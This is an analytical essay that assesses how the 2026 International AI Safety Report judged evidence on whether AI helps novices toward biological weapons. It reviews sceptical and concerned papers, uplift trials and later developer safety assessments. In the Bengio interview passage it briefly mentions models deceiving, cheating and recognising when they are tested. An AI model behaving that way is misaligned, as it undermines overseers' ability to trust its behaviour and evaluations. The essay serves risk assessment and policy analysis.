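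Bengio and colleagues describe the decisions accurately, and their box on the three companies includes the admissions that definitive evidence was missing. But the report relies too heavily on the decisions elsewhere. They appear in the list of key developments, the executive summary, the introduction and the opening of the biology section. In the executive summary they come under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing", with no mention of any uplift study. The word "several" leaves room for biology to be an exception, but few readers will notice. The decisions also aren't independent of the other evidence, because Anthropic relied partly on its planning trial. A reader who counts "AI substantially helped people" and "a developer could not rule out that AI helps people" as two reasons for concern has counted that trial twice.

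### Three meanings of "mixed"

"Mixed" could mean that the studies contradict one another, that they are too weak to settle the question, or that they measure different things.

The word suggests a contradiction, and the passage under the heading sets one trial that found substantial help against earlier ones that found little or none. But those trials tested different models, so both results can be right. Bengio and colleagues evidently think so, because they go on to explain why the older results no longer count for much.

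Reading "mixed" as "weak" fits the text best. Every criticism in the passage is about quality or age, and the later paragraph, which calls for larger studies, makes sense only if the evidence leans one way but is too weak to rely on. "Limited", the word used in the First Key Update, would have expressed this better than "mixed" and removed the apparent conflict between the two verdicts in section 2.1.4.

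The evidence is also mixed in that it is of different kinds, which the text could make clearer. The virology test measures a model's knowledge, Anthropic's trial measures people's plans, and the safeguard decisions reflect a company's doubts. Much of the rest of section 2.1.4 concerns specialised biological software, whose uplift has barely been tested with people. Bengio and colleagues cite one survey that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and another that found safeguards on only 3% of 375 tools. Developers are adding chat interfaces to such software, but there is little research on how much easier this makes it for novices to use.

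Progress in automating research is just as hard to translate into uplift. The First Key Update reports that AI "co-scientists" handle some tasks, such as generating hypotheses and designing experiments, that used to take teams of experts weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues also cite an evaluation of an autonomous research system whose papers had shallow literature reviews and whose experiments often failed. They conclude that AI still complements human researchers rather than replacing them.

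A government deciding which research to fund needs to know whether the evidence is weak or whether the studies measure different things. Repeating Anthropic's trial with several hundred people would fix the problem of small samples and give a much better estimate of how much Claude improves a written plan. It would not show whether anyone could carry the plan out, and results from the industry-funded laboratory study were not yet available.

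## How did experts on each side receive this judgement, and have later trials borne it out?

Few published reactions to the 2026 Report discuss its biology section in detail. Most of the debate takes place in papers that address the same question without responding to the report, and the main sceptical paper came out before either full edition. The later trials are more informative, and they support the view that AI helps novices a good deal with written and computer-based tasks. In the largest laboratory trial, however, AI did not clearly increase how many novices finished the work.

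### Reactions to the 2026 Report

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia posted notes on the biology section, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (Turner, 2026), on the day it came out. He wrote that the concerns of the 2025 Report had "materialized into concrete developments". His examples included o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test, the developers' new safeguards and the first use of AI to design a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people. He also highlighted the finding that 61.5% of the leading specialised biological software tools with high potential for misuse are fully open source. He remained sceptical about AI "co-scientists".

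Turner doesn't mention any uplift study, or the heading that describes the evidence on uplift as mixed. He treats o3's score as a leap from providing information to providing hands-on knowledge, which a written test can't show. But he ends by calling for laboratory studies of uplift, so he evidently didn't think the benchmarks had settled the question. If an academic who read section 2.1.4 itself mainly noticed the benchmark and the safeguards, a minister who read only the executive summary probably did too.

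BISI, a think tank, also accepts the report's findings in its briefing, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It argues that safeguards on the leading chatbots are unlikely to deal with the risk from open-source biological tools, which people can already download. It sees a realistic possibility that governments will regulate biological AI separately from other AI. That may be sensible, but it shifts attention to the tools whose uplift researchers have tested least.

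Bengio's remarks at the launch were more general. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the news site Transformer, he said a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article's examples are deception, cheating and models' awareness of being tested. When he said safeguards were falling behind, he gave cyberattacks as his example, and none of his quoted remarks is about biology.

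The sceptics' view of the judgement is harder to establish, because some of them worked on the report. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor helped to write both the 2026 Report and the main sceptical paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024). Their involvement makes it difficult to dismiss the report as the work of one camp, but it doesn't show that they agreed with every judgement in section 2.1.4, since Bengio's team had the final say.

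Peppin and colleagues doubted popular fears partly because uplift studies were still immature. In the report, Bengio and colleagues used the same weakness to discount the studies that found no uplift.

### The argument over hands-on skill

Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence justified the attention governments were giving to AI and biology. They examined two routes to harm. A chatbot could help someone find information and plan an attack, or specialised software could help someone design a harmful agent.

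They reviewed four studies of chatbots. The most alarming, by Soice and colleagues, had no comparison group using only the internet. The RAND and OpenAI trials had one and found no significant gain, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving a sample size. They also pointed out that information is only an early step, since an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Some estimates put the number of people with that skill at about 30,000 worldwide. They knew of no study that connected better information to success at the later stages.

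They were equally doubtful about specialised software. It performed unreliably on real problems, the data needed to improve it were scarce and expensive, and using it well took expertise. They therefore expected any added risk to come mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

Peppin and colleagues discuss the same o1 system card that supplied the most worrying chatbot figures in the 2025 Report. Bengio emphasised how often raters preferred o1's plans to those of experts, while Peppin and colleagues emphasised OpenAI's view that the models could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. Both accounts of the card are fair, but OpenAI had not tested novices.

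The sceptical case is weakest where it moves from "no significant uplift" to no meaningful increase in risk. Peppin and colleagues criticised the studies as immature and then relied on them for reassurance. Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models, so the sceptical side has commercial interests too. Still, Peppin and colleagues were right that evidence linking advice to laboratory success was missing. They also called biological harm from AI a future risk and wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

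They also noticed that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and a year later graded the plans in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial. One firm has therefore helped produce much of the evidence on both sides.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the assumption that most reassures sceptics, that novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge. They argue that people can put the elements of a successful technical project into words, so a language model can supply them. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a hazardous virology task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards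 a biological weapon.

The sceptics' best reply is that nobody in that exercise tried to carry out the guidance. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes get past the barrier, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because people who try and fail seldom become case studies.

Brent and McKelvey's side can also fairly reply that the null results came from old models and small samples, and that the belief that tacit knowledge will protect us needs evidence of its own. Evaluators who assume it will keep finding reasons not to worry, however good the models' advice becomes. The way to test both positions is to have novices try the work in a laboratory.

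### Two laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. They had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

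If o1 made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives three for the other group, although the successes it describes add up to two. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The researchers called the results consistent with uplift and said a larger study would be needed to measure it.

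On 18 February 2026, 15 days after the 2026 Report, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the stages of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI models ran without safety filters, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

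The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either.

The trial was large by the standards of the field but still too small for such a hard test. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

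In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it on a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

If 20 out of 100 novices completed a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that about 28 would complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. AI might therefore lower the success rate a little, leave it unchanged or more than double it. A fivefold gain is very unlikely. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

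The interval describes one typical task, but an attacker would need to complete many. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. But when the researchers used their model to estimate success on the three core tasks together, they got a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), which gave no sign that the gains compounded.

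AI seemed to help people get further even when they didn't finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its members also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials, so the trial didn't test some of the barriers that sceptics consider most important.

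The results do not fully support either side of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. That supports Brent and McKelvey's suspicion that the barrier is weaker than many assume, but it also left less for AI to add. The models did worse on a task that involved assembling DNA, often giving wrong answers, although much of the difficulty lay in information that can be written down.

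Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy users of AI were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells. Better training for participants might have changed that, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

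### Large gains on written and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, also February 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. The novices worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts.

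The headline result is that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure compares odds (successes divided by failures) rather than success rates. The success rate rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large gain, though novices with AI got most of the questions wrong.

Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight sets, and some participants had experience in testing language models, so the sample was narrower than "57 novices" suggests. In the one set where AI didn't help, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of AI's advantage. If so, AI helped on the other sets partly by finding the right information,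 although mistakes in the instructions and refusals by the models make this comparison less reliable.

In many of the tests, the models working alone beat the novices using them, which is a reason to expect uplift to grow as people learn to use AI better, even if the models stay the same.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports the same conclusion on written work. It found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology laboratory protocol, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is again a ratio of odds, so the difference in success rates depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the ratio would imply about 34% with AI. If 50% had, it would imply about 82%. The institute doesn't give the percentages alongside the ratio, so readers can't tell which is closer.

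The UK AI Security Institute's claim about physical work is harder to assess. It says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no result for people without AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, however, heavier use made no clear difference. More motivated people may both ask more questions and do better work, so neither pattern shows how much the AI itself helped.

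| Study | Participants | Work | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory | OpenAI's o1 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | Mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4; GPT-5 from August |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models of early to mid-2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | Written protocols and laboratory | Unnamed, released by October 2025 |

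The two larger trials used largely the same generation of models, which also produced the 2026 Report's most worrying evidence. The models' age therefore can't explain why one trial found a large gain and the other did not. The type of work is a much better explanation. When the computer trial's odds ratio is converted to a ratio of success rates, its interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's 0.74 to 2.62. This comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed, but it fits the gap between advice and execution that Bengio had described since 2025.

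For answering questions and writing plans, the trials bear out the report's statement that AI can help substantially more than the internet, but they don't establish this for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes the evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory tasks as mixed. It adds that the effect may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Neither of the two laboratory trials tested experts.

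### The models of 2026

Developers' judgements have become more alarming since the 2026 Report. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help such a person. The company's open question is now whether its models can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, and it concludes, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not.

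Anthropic had already found this judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company's conclusions about what a model could do carry more weight than the doubts of 2025, but they do not show that novices have become better at laboratory work.

Small samples are still a problem. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic's judgement depends mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than 10 experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

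OpenAI placed the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. ChatGPT Agent had been in the same category a year earlier, so the category is little help in judging how much the models improved in between. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes Sol as highly capable, but found that it refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. These results soon applied to an older model, because on 3 September OpenAI released what its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had made widely available.

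The UN's new scientific panel has added little on biology so far. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists biotechnology among the fields where AI may allow novices to do harm. It also mentions, in a passage on cybersecurity, that AI might help private actors with biological threats. The executive summary gives no estimate of uplift. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so its warning is not an independent check on his earlier judgement.
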